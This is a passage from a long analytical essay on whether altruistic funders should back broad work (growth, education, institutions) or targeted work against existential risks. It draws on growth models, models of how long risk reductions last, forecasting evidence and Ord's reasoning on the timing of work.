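3. there is a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war causes human extinction
4. getting through this period in 99 years instead of 100 would make the initial war 1 percent less likely.

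Multiplying the four factors gives 0.01⁴, so one year's faster development lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. To value this reduction, Beckstead assumes at least a 1 percent chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance that it survives for 100 trillion. Humanity's expected future is then at least 10 billion years long (0.01 × 0.01 × 10¹⁴), and a 1-in-100-million chance of saving 10 billion years is worth 100 expected years of civilization. He therefore thinks the effect on risk could far outweigh the direct benefit of reaching a higher standard of living a year sooner.

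He warns that somebody else might produce an equally good calculation in which the same year of progress leads to an expected loss of 100 years. He is open to that, and doubts only that the effects on risk cancel out. Greaves and Tarsney describe a similar argument about many social variables, including average educational attainment. There are reasons to think that more of each would help in the long run and reasons to think it would hurt, and these probably do not balance exactly. That may be true, but it is little help to a funder who cannot tell whether the net effect is good or bad. Someone who thinks the effect is 55 percent likely to be +100 years and 45 percent likely to be −100 should expect a gain of 10 years, but a small change in those probabilities would turn the expected gain into a loss.

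The fourth factor is the most likely to have the wrong sign. It rests on the assumption that the danger of war builds up over time, so that a shorter dangerous period means less danger. That fits a nuclear standoff, where each year brings some chance of a false alarm, but it fits a dangerous invention less well, since faster development also brings the invention forward. Greaves and Tarsney give an example in which speed makes things worse. The risk from AI may depend on the values of the governments and companies that are dominant when human-level systems arrive. If those values tend to improve over time, faster growth means that the systems arrive when the values have had less time to improve.

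### Growth and the chance of survival

Economists have tried to work out with formal models whether economic growth raises or lowers catastrophic risk. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, the yearly risk rises with the production of ordinary goods and falls with the production of safety. Faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous, but it improves the chance of long-run survival because people sooner want to spend heavily on safety. According to the abstract, however, a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid in the end if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

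*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) rebuilds this argument in stages, the first of which leaves out policy. Each level of technology carries some yearly risk, and the total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there. Faster growth lowers the total by reducing the years spent at each level. If technology stopped advancing, even a small constant risk would eventually lead to catastrophe. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

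All this helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safer, and the second stage gives a reason why it might. A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

yearly risk = δ × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ, α and β are constants. Better technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption lowers it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so the planner gives up a larger share. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ at 1.5, doubling someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth about 65 percent less to them. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because the yearly risk then rises for a while but eventually falls towards zero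 quickly enough.

Clancy reviews some evidence that rich societies shift towards safety. Health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. This evidence is correlational, and most of it concerns safety that benefits the people who pay for it, so it is weaker evidence that countries will pay to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly foreigners or not yet born.

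Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a risk today of 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The risk peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Almost all of this gain comes from the assumed 0.1 percent, since the jump skips ten years of risk at roughly that rate. In the simulation, society also gives up nothing for safety until the risk peaks, which is not how governments behave. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that adjusting the formula can remove this feature without changing the long-run results.

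To compare these results with the targeted estimates, one needs a cost. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord guesses that bringing all progress forward by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive. If that costs about $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and a century of civilization contains 10 billion lives, the results look like this:

| Source of the risk estimate | Fall in risk from one year's faster development | Expected years gained if 10 billion are at stake | Lives per $100 |
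|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead's example | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 80,000 Hours' range for great-power war | 5 in a million to 2 in 10,000 | 50,000 to 2 million | 5 to 200 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation | 7 in 10,000 | 7 million | 700 |

The second row replaces Beckstead's first three factors with the 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war causes an existential catastrophe this century. With the same number of lives at stake (10¹⁸), the pandemic programme in the previous section saved 200 lives per $100. Faster development could therefore be anywhere from 20,000 times less cost-effective than that programme to a few times more, assuming it does good rather than harm. The cost is also very uncertain, because a well-chosen project might advance progress far more cheaply than the average worker does.

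### What the growth models leave out

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. They also give an example in which technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. If the danger from technology grows like the square root of time and safety measures divide it by the square of time, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and humanity may survive. If the danger instead grows like time to the power 1.5 and safety measures improve as before, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. An education system that produced more engineers but no more regulators might push the world toward the second case.

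The second stage also assumes that the planner makes the best possible choices. Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that safety is a global public good. Even a large country bears only a fraction of the total risk, so each would rather leave the expense to others. He also objects that the original paper treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most people who expect a catastrophe expect it from new technology. The later model addresses this by making the risk depend directly on technology, but it doesn't address the public goods problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

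Rivalry is a particularly worrying kind of failure because getting richer may not by itself make rival countries cautious. One contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper, argued that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build human-level AI and finds that giving each company more resources always brings forward the AI's expected arrival. This can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether the resources are above or below a cutoff.

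Some risks may also come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. Suppose each new invention carries a fixed chance of destroying the world when people first use it. Inventing faster then makes no difference to the total risk, because the world takes the same risks sooner. If several inventions at once are more dangerous than the same inventions one at a time, speed increases the total risk. Policy can change the effect of speed. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so it is more economical when many happen together, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on this sort of risk ambiguous.

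Other readers think the models justify only a small change of mind. Greaves and Tarsney call Aschenbrenner's argument inconclusive because it considers only one factor, and the balance of all the factors remains unclear. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which critiques the original paper and was written with input from Trammell, advises readers not to change their views much. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more limited claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, so there is no trade-off between prosperity and survival up to that rate. Because there is a trade-off beyond it, a funder would need to know whether the world's growth is above or below that rate.

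Such a trade-off may not justify much growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by advanced AI in which faster growth raises the risk of extinction up to some limit. If extra consumption loses its value quickly (the equivalent of γ above 1), a planner should accept very little risk of extinction no matter how fast the economy would grow. So when γ is above 1, people have strong reasons to pay for safety as they get richer, but little to gain from taking risks to get richer still.

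### If progress brings the end forward

Ord asks what advancing progress is worth even before anyone estimates the risk. Suppose humanity reaches every future stage of its development one year early. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out, it skips one year at its present level and gains one at its final level. If the present year is worth 1 and the final year would be worth 10, the net gain is 9. The gain would be the same whether the end was a million or a billion years away, provided the final level was the same.

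But if humanity ends because of something it invents, the end also comes a year early. No extra year at the end makes up for the one skipped now, so the advance loses 1. On this simple account, general progress is slightly harmful unless it improves the mixture of technologies or reduces the danger in some other way.

Ord adds that the answer may change again if the advance lets humanity avoid the risk it would have run during the skipped year, which is the benefit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner count. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, an advance of one year loses one year of present life and gains 0.1 percent of the remaining future. That is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present one. With Beckstead's much lower risk, the future would have to be worth more than 100 million such years, and he thinks it is worth far more. The two positions therefore differ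 mainly over whether risk builds up over time or arises at particular points in humanity's development, and less over how long the future is.

A permanent increase in the pace of progress would matter more than a single advance, since its benefit or harm grows with the length of the future. If progress were permanently 1 percent faster and humanity still ended at the same stage of development, about 1 percent of the future's value would be lost. But such speed-ups may be rare. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that any one group of early farmers only made it start sooner. The same could be true of a new teaching method that other countries would have found within 20 years.

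There may also be a limit to how much growth can improve people's lives. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that faster growth makes every later generation better off, which would add up to an enormous benefit over millions of years. Greaves and Tarsney reply that, beyond a certain income, more money seems to add little to well-being, and that the Earth can support only so many people. Faster growth would then bring the world to the same plateau sooner. They make an exception for settling other star systems. The expansion of the universe reduces the number of galaxies within reach every year, so an earlier start could raise the plateau itself.

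### How long the effect lasts

Education and institutions might lower risk for many generations, while a quarantine plan may lower it only until the next redesign. Thorstad works out how much this difference matters with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. In the model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of human extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of 4 centuries if the risk is 20 percent and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

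If a project cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in this century only, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus the value of everything after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, because the *r* cancels. A 10 percent cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, the same percentage cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future is worth less because it is likely to be shorter.

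If the project cuts the risk by the same fraction *f* in every century, it gains (*v*/*r*) × *f*/(1 − *f*). With *r* at 20 percent and *f* at 10 percent, this is about 0.56*v*, compared with 0.1*v* for a cut that lasts one century. The following table uses the same model to add a lower level of risk and a cut that lasts five centuries.

| How long a 10% cut in risk lasts | Gain if the risk is 20% a century | Gain if the risk is 0.2% a century |
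|---|---|---|
| This century only | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Five centuries | 0.35*v* | 0.50*v* |
| Every century | 0.56*v* | 56*v* |

In a dangerous world, an institution that lasts five centuries provides more than 60 percent of the benefit of a permanent one, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to enjoy the rest. In a safer world, nearly all the benefit comes after the first five centuries, and a permanent improvement is worth more than 500 times as much as one that lasts a century.

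In the same model, a weak but lasting reform can match a strong temporary one. With a 20 percent risk per century, permanently cutting the risk by 2 percent is as good as cutting it by 10 percent for this century only. With a 0.2 percent risk, a permanent cut of 0.02 percent is enough. This favours institutional change, provided somebody can show that it will last. Thorstad finds it plausible that an institution could reduce risk for several centuries, but not for millions of years. Greaves and Tarsney see no clear mechanism that would make cultural or political improvements persist, and they note that people have been pushing values and institutions in competing directions for thousands of years.

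Ordinary schooling may belong in the first row of the table. Someone who leaves school this year will vote and work for perhaps 60 years, and their schooling then stops affecting risk unless it has changed how the next generation learns. So a broad intervention doesn't necessarily last longer than a targeted one. A treaty banning a type of weapon, for example, is targeted and could easily outlast a school curriculum.

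### The time of perils

A constant risk is a strong assumption, and the results change greatly if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at 20 percent a century for some time, then falls permanently to 0.1 percent if humanity survives. The safe period is worth about 999 centuries, so anything that helps humanity reach it becomes very valuable. The first row of this table comes from Thorstad, and the other two follow from the same assumptions.

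| Achievement | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by 10% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* |
| Cut the risk by 10% until the perils end | 32*v* | 43*v* | 30*v* |
| End the perils one year sooner | 1.4*v* | 0.7*v* | 0.2*v* |

Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent was worth 0.1*v* before. With two centuries of peril it is worth 16*v*, or 160*v* if the later risk falls to 0.01 percent instead. But the value shrinks quickly as the period of peril gets longer. With 50 centuries it is back to about 0.1*v*, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving them.

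A short time of perils therefore favours interventions that work soon and reduces the advantage of lasting reforms. Keeping the cut in risk in place throughout only doubles its value if the perils last two centuries, but multiplies it by about 11 if they last ten centuries. Slow reforms also take effect too late for part of the danger. If pupils need 40 years to reach positions of influence, they will miss the first fifth of a two-century danger.

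The bottom row applies to economic growth. If growth brings the safe period closer, as Aschenbrenner suggests, and the perils last two centuries, each year saved is worth more than a century of present life. Faster growth could still be harmful if it raised the risk in the meantime. In the two-century case, raising this century's risk by 1 percent, from 20 to 20.2 percent, would be enough to cancel the benefit of ending the perils a year sooner.

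Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high today usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. The usual answer is that humanity will become wiser, which broad work on education and institutions is meant to help with. Thorstad considers how much greater unity among nations could contribute. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people started to care about everybody instead of only its own citizens, it would protect 20 times as many people, and the increase would be smaller for a larger country. He thinks this is far too little to explain a 200-fold fall in risk, from 20 percent a century to 0.1 percent.

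He allows that several improvements together might be enough. For example, three independent changes that each reduced the risk by a factor of six would be sufficient. But a sixfold reduction is a lot to expect from any one change, and he has not found a detailed argument that schooling, patience or better government could achieve it.

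## Whether the danger can be foreseen well enough to target it

Even someone who doubts that better schools and governments will make the world safe may have a reason to fund them, because targeted work helps only if the danger is real and people can act on it in advance. Several writers argue that altruists in past centuries could hardly ever have found work that met both conditions, and that we may be no better able to find it now.

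### The argument from past centuries

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about the telephone in a novel about the future and decides to help later generations make the best possible use of rapid long-distance communication. Drafting designs for a telephone would make no sense, because he has no idea how one might work. Beckstead thinks he would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the invention to people who know more.

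Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, makes a similar case using the example of an altruist in 1800, who would have known almost nothing of modern biology, economics or physics. He would almost certainly have failed to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, but he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and cooperative institutions would be valuable. Tomasik doubts that people today would do much better at picking a specific area more than a few decades ahead.

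*Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes a harsher version from the essayist Gwern Branwen. An Englishman in 1500 decides that preventing humanity's destruction is the most important task, so he spends his life on worthless research into the Devil and the Apocalypse. If he had worked, invested or made scientific discoveries instead, he would have contributed a little to the growth that eventually produced vaccines, rockets and the wealth to pay for protection against real dangers.

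The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this doubt earlier, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). He asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation. According to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, he then asked whether we can foresee the technology of the next century.

All four versions support the same argument. People in the past could not identify the specific dangers and technologies that would matter most centuries later, or could do nothing useful about them. But they could have strengthened general capacities, which would have helped later generations handle whatever came up. We know about as little of the coming centuries as they knew of ours, so we should prefer broad work too.

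These are thought experiments, and nobody has compared what broad and targeted altruists of the time achieved. The writers also disagree about which broad work would have been best. Branwen recommends science and economic growth, while Tomasik leaves technology and growth off his list because he is unsure whether speeding them up does good or harm. An altruist in 1500 would have had to choose between these recommendations, and the choice mattered because science led to nuclear weapons as well as vaccines.

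The telephone is also an imperfect analogy for a danger. Beckstead used it in a discussion of infinite value, to suggest that even someone who hopes for an infinitely good outcome should mostly help humanity to survive and flourish. He says the analogy depends on three conditions: later people will want the technology, they will be vastly better at producing it, and there is no very effective way to work on it directly now. Protection against a future danger could meet all three conditions and still be urgent, because people can wait an extra century for the telephone, but protection against extinction has to arrive before the danger does.

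Beckstead made some allowance for this in his July 2013 talk. According to Tomasik, he compared helping future people with their specific challenges to helping a foreign country that no one has visited recently. He also noted that sometimes only the present generation can work on a problem, as with climate change, though this is less clearly true of risks from future technology.

### Ord's reply

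Ord replies that earlier centuries are a misleading comparison because people then had so little to target. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work on those technologies should achieve much more than similar efforts could have before.

The age of our species supports the claim about earlier centuries. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord says that *Homo sapiens* has survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries, so those risks can't be very high. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 500 million. Even a risk of 0.1 percent per century would have left only a 14 percent chance. Ord's estimate for the present century, one in six, is more than 150 times that 0.1 percent. Branwen's Englishman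 would therefore have had very little existential risk to remove, even if he had studied a real danger such as asteroids instead of the Devil.

Ord's figures also weaken the historical case for broad work. If they are right, five centuries of scientific and economic progress have raised existential risk enormously, despite producing vaccines and asteroid surveys, so that progress isn't an example of broad work making humanity safer. This objection applies less to Tomasik's version, because he wants to promote wisdom and peace ahead of technology. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity's power has grown exponentially in recent centuries without a matching growth in wisdom.

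Ord's reply shows that there are now plenty of risks to target, but we may still have misidentified the largest one. A funder in 1950 who looked for the largest existential risk would probably have chosen nuclear war. Ord now attributes more than three-quarters of the total risk this century to AI and engineered pandemics. He also expects new risks to arise faster and faster as humanity becomes more powerful. If he is right, the largest danger in 2100 may be one that nobody has thought of yet, and the historical argument still largely holds against projects meant to help that late.

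But a funder can do a lot of good without finding the largest danger. A funder who chose to work on preventing nuclear war in 1950 would have been addressing a real threat, which still exists. Suppose a dollar of targeted work does ten times as much good as a dollar of broad work if the danger is real, and no good otherwise. Targeted work is then better as long as the danger is more than 10 percent likely to be real. Nuclear war and laboratory accidents clearly meet that threshold, while the Englishman's Apocalypse falls far short of it. Tomasik agrees that anyone who could guess a specific area with decent precision would achieve high leverage.

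### What forecasters have managed

The chance of picking a real danger depends on how far ahead people can predict, and researchers have tested this ability mostly over short periods. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) reviews the evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that political and economic experts often forecast very poorly, in some contexts little better than chance. He later wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance five years out, and that he saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Tarsney thinks this may be too pessimistic, because the experts in Tetlock's data remained significantly better than chance even as their accuracy fell.

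A few researchers have directly compared short-term and long-term forecasts and consistently found that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Makridakis and Hibon reported this in 1979, and unpublished data from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project suggest the same. In 2013, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would have. If so, the forecasters probably shared some bias, such as expecting changes too soon, since ignorance alone should do no worse than guessing.

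There is much less evidence about forecasts that look more than ten years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser surveyed the studies of such forecasts in 2019 and argued that they support only limited conclusions. Many of the forecasts are imprecise or give no probabilities. It is also hard to tell how difficult the questions were, which matters because a forecaster who predicts only easy things will look skilled. Tarsney knows of no data set for forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

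Nobody can yet check the accuracy of the forecasts that matter most here. In the tournament that Clancy used, forecasters answered questions about engineered pathogens up to 2100, and the superforecasters' skill at short-term questions may not carry over to the rest of the century. For AI, the expert estimates of existential catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill cite differ by a factor of ten, and even agreement among the experts would not show that their estimates were accurate.

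A poor record at predicting events weakens the case for targeted work less than it might seem, because the funder often needs to know only how frequent a danger is. Astronomers can't say in which century the next large asteroid will hit, but they can estimate from past impacts how often to expect one. Laboratory accidents also leave a record, though a shorter one. Foresight matters much more for a danger that has never occurred in any form, because the funder has to rely on an argument about how it could happen.

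### Broad work needs foresight too

Broad work may require looking even further ahead, since its benefits arrive through long chains of effects. Tomasik uses safer seat belts to show how unstable judgments about such chains can be. Seat belts prevent injuries, but the people they save go on to eat chickens and fish, which may cause more suffering than the belts prevent. Safer cars could also mean more driving and more parking lots, leaving less land on which wild animals live short and painful lives. But more driving worsens climate change, which could make the world less stable. Each added effect reverses the conclusion. Many people will not share Tomasik's concern for wild animals, but his point applies to other values too. If someone assumes that the effects they haven't examined cancel out, their answer depends on where they stopped looking.

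Tomasik's response is to favour goals that seem good across a wide range of scenarios. Those goals may be open to the same doubts. Peace, for example, could help a tyranny to last. As a rough way to approach this, his essay treats undiscovered considerations as random draws from the same distribution as the known ones. He imagines a man who keeps changing his mind about giving blood. Five discoveries have moved the man's opinion by 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1, where positive numbers favour giving. The average is 1, but the standard error is 2.6, so the man can't tell which way the next discovery is likely to point. If he had made 100 discoveries with the same average and a similar spread, the standard error would be about 0.6, and he could be fairly confident that new ones would favour giving on average.

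Magnus Vinding objected to Tomasik that real considerations depend on one another in complex ways, which would make them much harder to model. Even so, the method distinguishes two easily confused cases: a funder who has examined many effects of promoting peace and found nearly all of them good, and one who calls peace a robust goal without having examined many effects. Only the first has much reason to expect that unforeseen effects will also be good.

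### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Some predictions about the remote future are easy but useless for deciding what to do. Tarsney can safely predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but he can't do much about it. He can also predictably change where some photons will be in a billion years by pointing a laser at the sky, but this makes no difference to anyone. An altruist needs to predict how a choice will change something that matters. The epistemic challenge to longtermism is that, as we look further ahead, this ability may shrink faster than the stakes grow.

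Tarsney focuses on the possibility that our influence fades over time. A project might make just institutions more likely in 100 years but have almost no effect on whether they exist in a million years, because so much else will have happened by then.

He turns this into a model, which Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a talk that shares the paper's title, explains with a choice between two grants of $1 million. One grant pays for biosecurity research to help humanity survive the next thousand years. The other gives cash to very poor people, which he values at 3,000 years of healthy life. The benefit of the research is

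benefit = *p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)] × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where time *t* starts a thousand years from now and

- *p* is the increase in the chance that humanity is still alive at that point
- *v*ₑ is the yearly value of civilization on Earth
- *v*ₛ is the yearly value of civilization in each other star system that people have settled, and *n*(*t*) is the number of those systems
- *r* is approximately the yearly chance of a nullifying event, meaning one after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years.

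A nullifying event ends the benefit of the original project, and it can be bad or good. Humanity might survive the first thousand years and then destroy itself in a war a century later. Or it might die out, and another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and do all the good that humanity would have done. The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no such event has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney chooses a very low value for *p*. He assumes that if humanity did nothing for a thousand years except try to stay alive, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars is about 2 trillionths of humanity's resources over that time, so if every dollar achieves the same amount, *p* is 2 in 100 trillion. He also assumes that Earth supports the equivalent of 3 billion happy lives, that each settled star system is worth a tenth as much, and that settlement spreads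 at a tenth of the speed of light.

The table below shows the formula's results for these numbers, with settlement starting right after the first thousand years. A result of 1 means the research does as much good as the cash.

| Yearly chance of a nullifying event | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other star systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 11 |
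| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 110,000 |

If humanity stays on Earth, the benefit is *p* × *v*ₑ / *r*, and the research does more good than the cash only if nullifying events happen less than once every 50 million years on average. If humanity settles space, they only need to be rarer than about once every 5,500 years. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time, so making nullifying events ten times rarer makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable.

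This sensitivity gives unlikely possibilities a lot of weight. Suppose someone is almost certain that the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 but thinks there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that it is 1 in 100,000. With settlement, that remote possibility alone makes the research slightly better than the cash. Tarsney concludes that longtermism mostly survives the challenge if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it survives only because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He also takes the model as weak evidence that we should plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

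The result for a given targeted project may depend much less on space settlement, because *p* could be far higher than Tarsney's lower bound. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI imply that $1 million reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe this century by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times his *p*. If only a tenth of that gain lasted for a thousand years, AI work would do as much good as the cash, even if humanity stayed on Earth and the yearly chance of a nullifying event was 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore depends again on whether anyone can know what such work achieves.

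### Why extinction is an exception

An action's influence lasts longer when it decides between outcomes that are hard to reverse. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity can't recover from it. Survival is easier to reverse, because later generations can still destroy themselves, but in the model that possibility adds to *r* only in line with how likely it is. Political reforms usually have a less lasting influence, because later governments may repeal them or might have introduced them anyway.

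Suppose that events like these nullify a reform's effect once a century on average, while events that nullify the effect of preventing extinction happen once every 10,000 years. After a thousand years, the chance of still making a difference is about 1 in 22,000 for the reform and about 90 percent for preventing extinction. These rates are invented, but they show how two projects with equally large initial effects can have very different effects on the far future.

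*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* points out that an existential catastrophe could happen in our own time, that it would rule out any later recovery, and that concerted action could prevent it. A funder can therefore affect the whole of humanity's future by targeting an event in the near future. The funder needs to predict only that there is a danger in the next few decades and that the project would reduce it, not what people will do with the next million years. The online post *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* similarly treats avoiding extinction as an exception to the general lack of evidence about how to guide the long-term future. It argues that biosecurity and AI safety may offer clear ways to intervene, whereas nothing offers direct control over how good the future will be.

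Broad work that prevents extinction has equally lasting effects, but its funder has to predict more, including how schooling today will change future voters and how those voters will change the risk. The exception doesn't cover targeted attempts to improve the far future in other ways unless they also prevent something hard to undo, such as a permanent dictatorship.

### What a funder can ask

Before paying for targeted work, a funder can ask whether anyone knows how the danger would cause harm and where the project would interrupt it. Each step in that account needs independent support from records, experiments or well-tested theory. Detail is not enough, since Branwen's Englishman could have found a detailed story in the Book of Revelation. Astronomy and physics support the steps for asteroids. Support for engineered pandemics is partial, because experiments such as the mousepox one back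 up the early steps but not the last, from a terrible pandemic to extinction.

How near the danger is also matters. The evidence on forecasting gives little reason to trust detailed predictions more than a decade or so ahead, and even Tomasik's more generous limit is a few decades. The further off a danger is, the less we know about what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and it is also a reason to delay some work. Stable dangers such as asteroids are different, because impacts will be about as frequent in 200 years as they are now.

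The funder should then ask how much of the benefit would remain if the forecast were partly wrong. Suppose a vaccine against one virus would remove 2 percent of the risk from engineered pandemics if that virus turned out to be the threat, and nothing otherwise. A network of laboratories that can detect any unfamiliar pathogen would remove 0.5 percent whichever pathogen turned out to be the threat. If both cost the same, the vaccine is the better choice only if the funder is more than 25 percent sure that it has picked the right virus.

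## When to act: the power of early work and the risk of wasting it

A vaccine that is a poor investment today may be a good one in ten years, when researchers know more about which viruses to fear. So a funder that doubts it has found the right target can keep its money and wait. But waiting has drawbacks too, and they vary greatly between kinds of work.

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord discusses five considerations that affect when work does the most good. Nearsightedness favours waiting. Course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early, but only for some kinds of work.

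### Ord's five considerations

Ord illustrates how nearsightedness can waste work by imagining someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find out that another risk was larger, that she studied the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If each of these has an independent 40 percent chance of happening, her work has only a 13 percent chance of keeping its full value (0.6 to the fourth power). Someone who does similar work when the danger is closer is less likely to run into these problems. Nearsightedness matters less for building up money, political influence and committed supporters, because these can be redirected to whatever turns out to be important.

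Course setting, or working out which direction to take, is worth more the sooner it happens. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it should be training generalists, each year before anyone notices is another year of misdirected training.

An early start also leaves more time to benefit from what Ord calls self-improvement, meaning any lasting improvement in a person or an organisation. If a year of study makes a researcher 10 percent more productive, she gains the equivalent of three years' work if she has 30 working years left, but only half a year's if she has five. For an organisation, reducing the chance of collapse is an especially important improvement.

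Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Investing money is the simplest way, but recruiting people who go on to recruit others may be faster. Ord thinks an extra hour of recruitment early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. That would take growth of about 20 percent a year for 25 years. At 10 percent a year, the same hour would produce only 11 hours. Growth also slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and recruiting too quickly can change its values or make it fall apart.

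Serial depth matters when a project has stages that must follow one another. Builders can't start the second floor of a skyscraper before the first, however many of them there are. If protection against a danger takes five successive rounds of research of four years each, somebody has to begin 20 years ahead. Ord is least certain about this consideration. The examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most, and people who start a long sequence early may find they chose the wrong problem.

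He concludes that people should focus more on course setting, self-improvement and growth early on, and more on researching specific risks later. He finds it plausible that specific research now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. On those figures, an hour of recruitment today is worth at least a hundred times an hour of specific research. Both figures are guesses, and he makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, makes the subject academically respectable, or gives a new movement something concrete to offer its members.

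Early work of this sort is indirect, but it doesn't have to be broad. A fellowship that trains specialists in pandemic prevention produces growth while targeting a specific danger. Better schools also produce capable people, but few of those people will work on existential risk. Ord's argument therefore gives a funder more reason to build capacity for targeted work than to pay for general education.

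The advice also depends on how far away the dangers are. In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and he expected the best career advice to move towards specialist technical work as the date approached. Twelve years later, the Effective Altruism Forum brought his essay back to readers' attention, and an editor there asked whether the movement should have spent the decade building money, power and general expertise. One commenter thought so, and complained that the movement had repeatedly drawn talent and resources away from the things that made it grow. A few comments from insiders can't settle the question, but they suggest that the movement did not simply follow Ord's advice.

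### A break-even rule

In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord writes that early action has more leverage, meaning that each unit of money or work removes more risk, but is more easily wasted. He recommends that people acting far ahead of a danger mostly build knowledge and capacity, which benefit from the extra leverage without requiring an accurate understanding of the danger.

A simple rule shows how much leverage is enough. Suppose that a dollar of late work removes one unit of risk. A dollar of early work removes *L* units if the work proves relevant, which has probability *p*, and otherwise removes nothing. On average it removes *pL* units, so early work is better when

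*pL* > 1

If *p* is 0.3, early work has to be more than 3.3 times as effective as late work when it succeeds. A project that would be five times as effective is worth funding now, since 0.3 × 5 is 1.5, even though seven in ten projects like it will achieve nothing. For a project that would be twice as effective, the result is 0.6, and the funder should wait.

*L* measures what early work achieves if it proves relevant. Ord's figure of less than a tenth already includes the chance that it doesn't, so it corresponds to *pL*, and multiplying it by *p* would count the risk of waste twice. If *pL* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.3, then *L* is a third. Early research can be less effective than late research even when it addresses the right problem, partly because later researchers have better tools.

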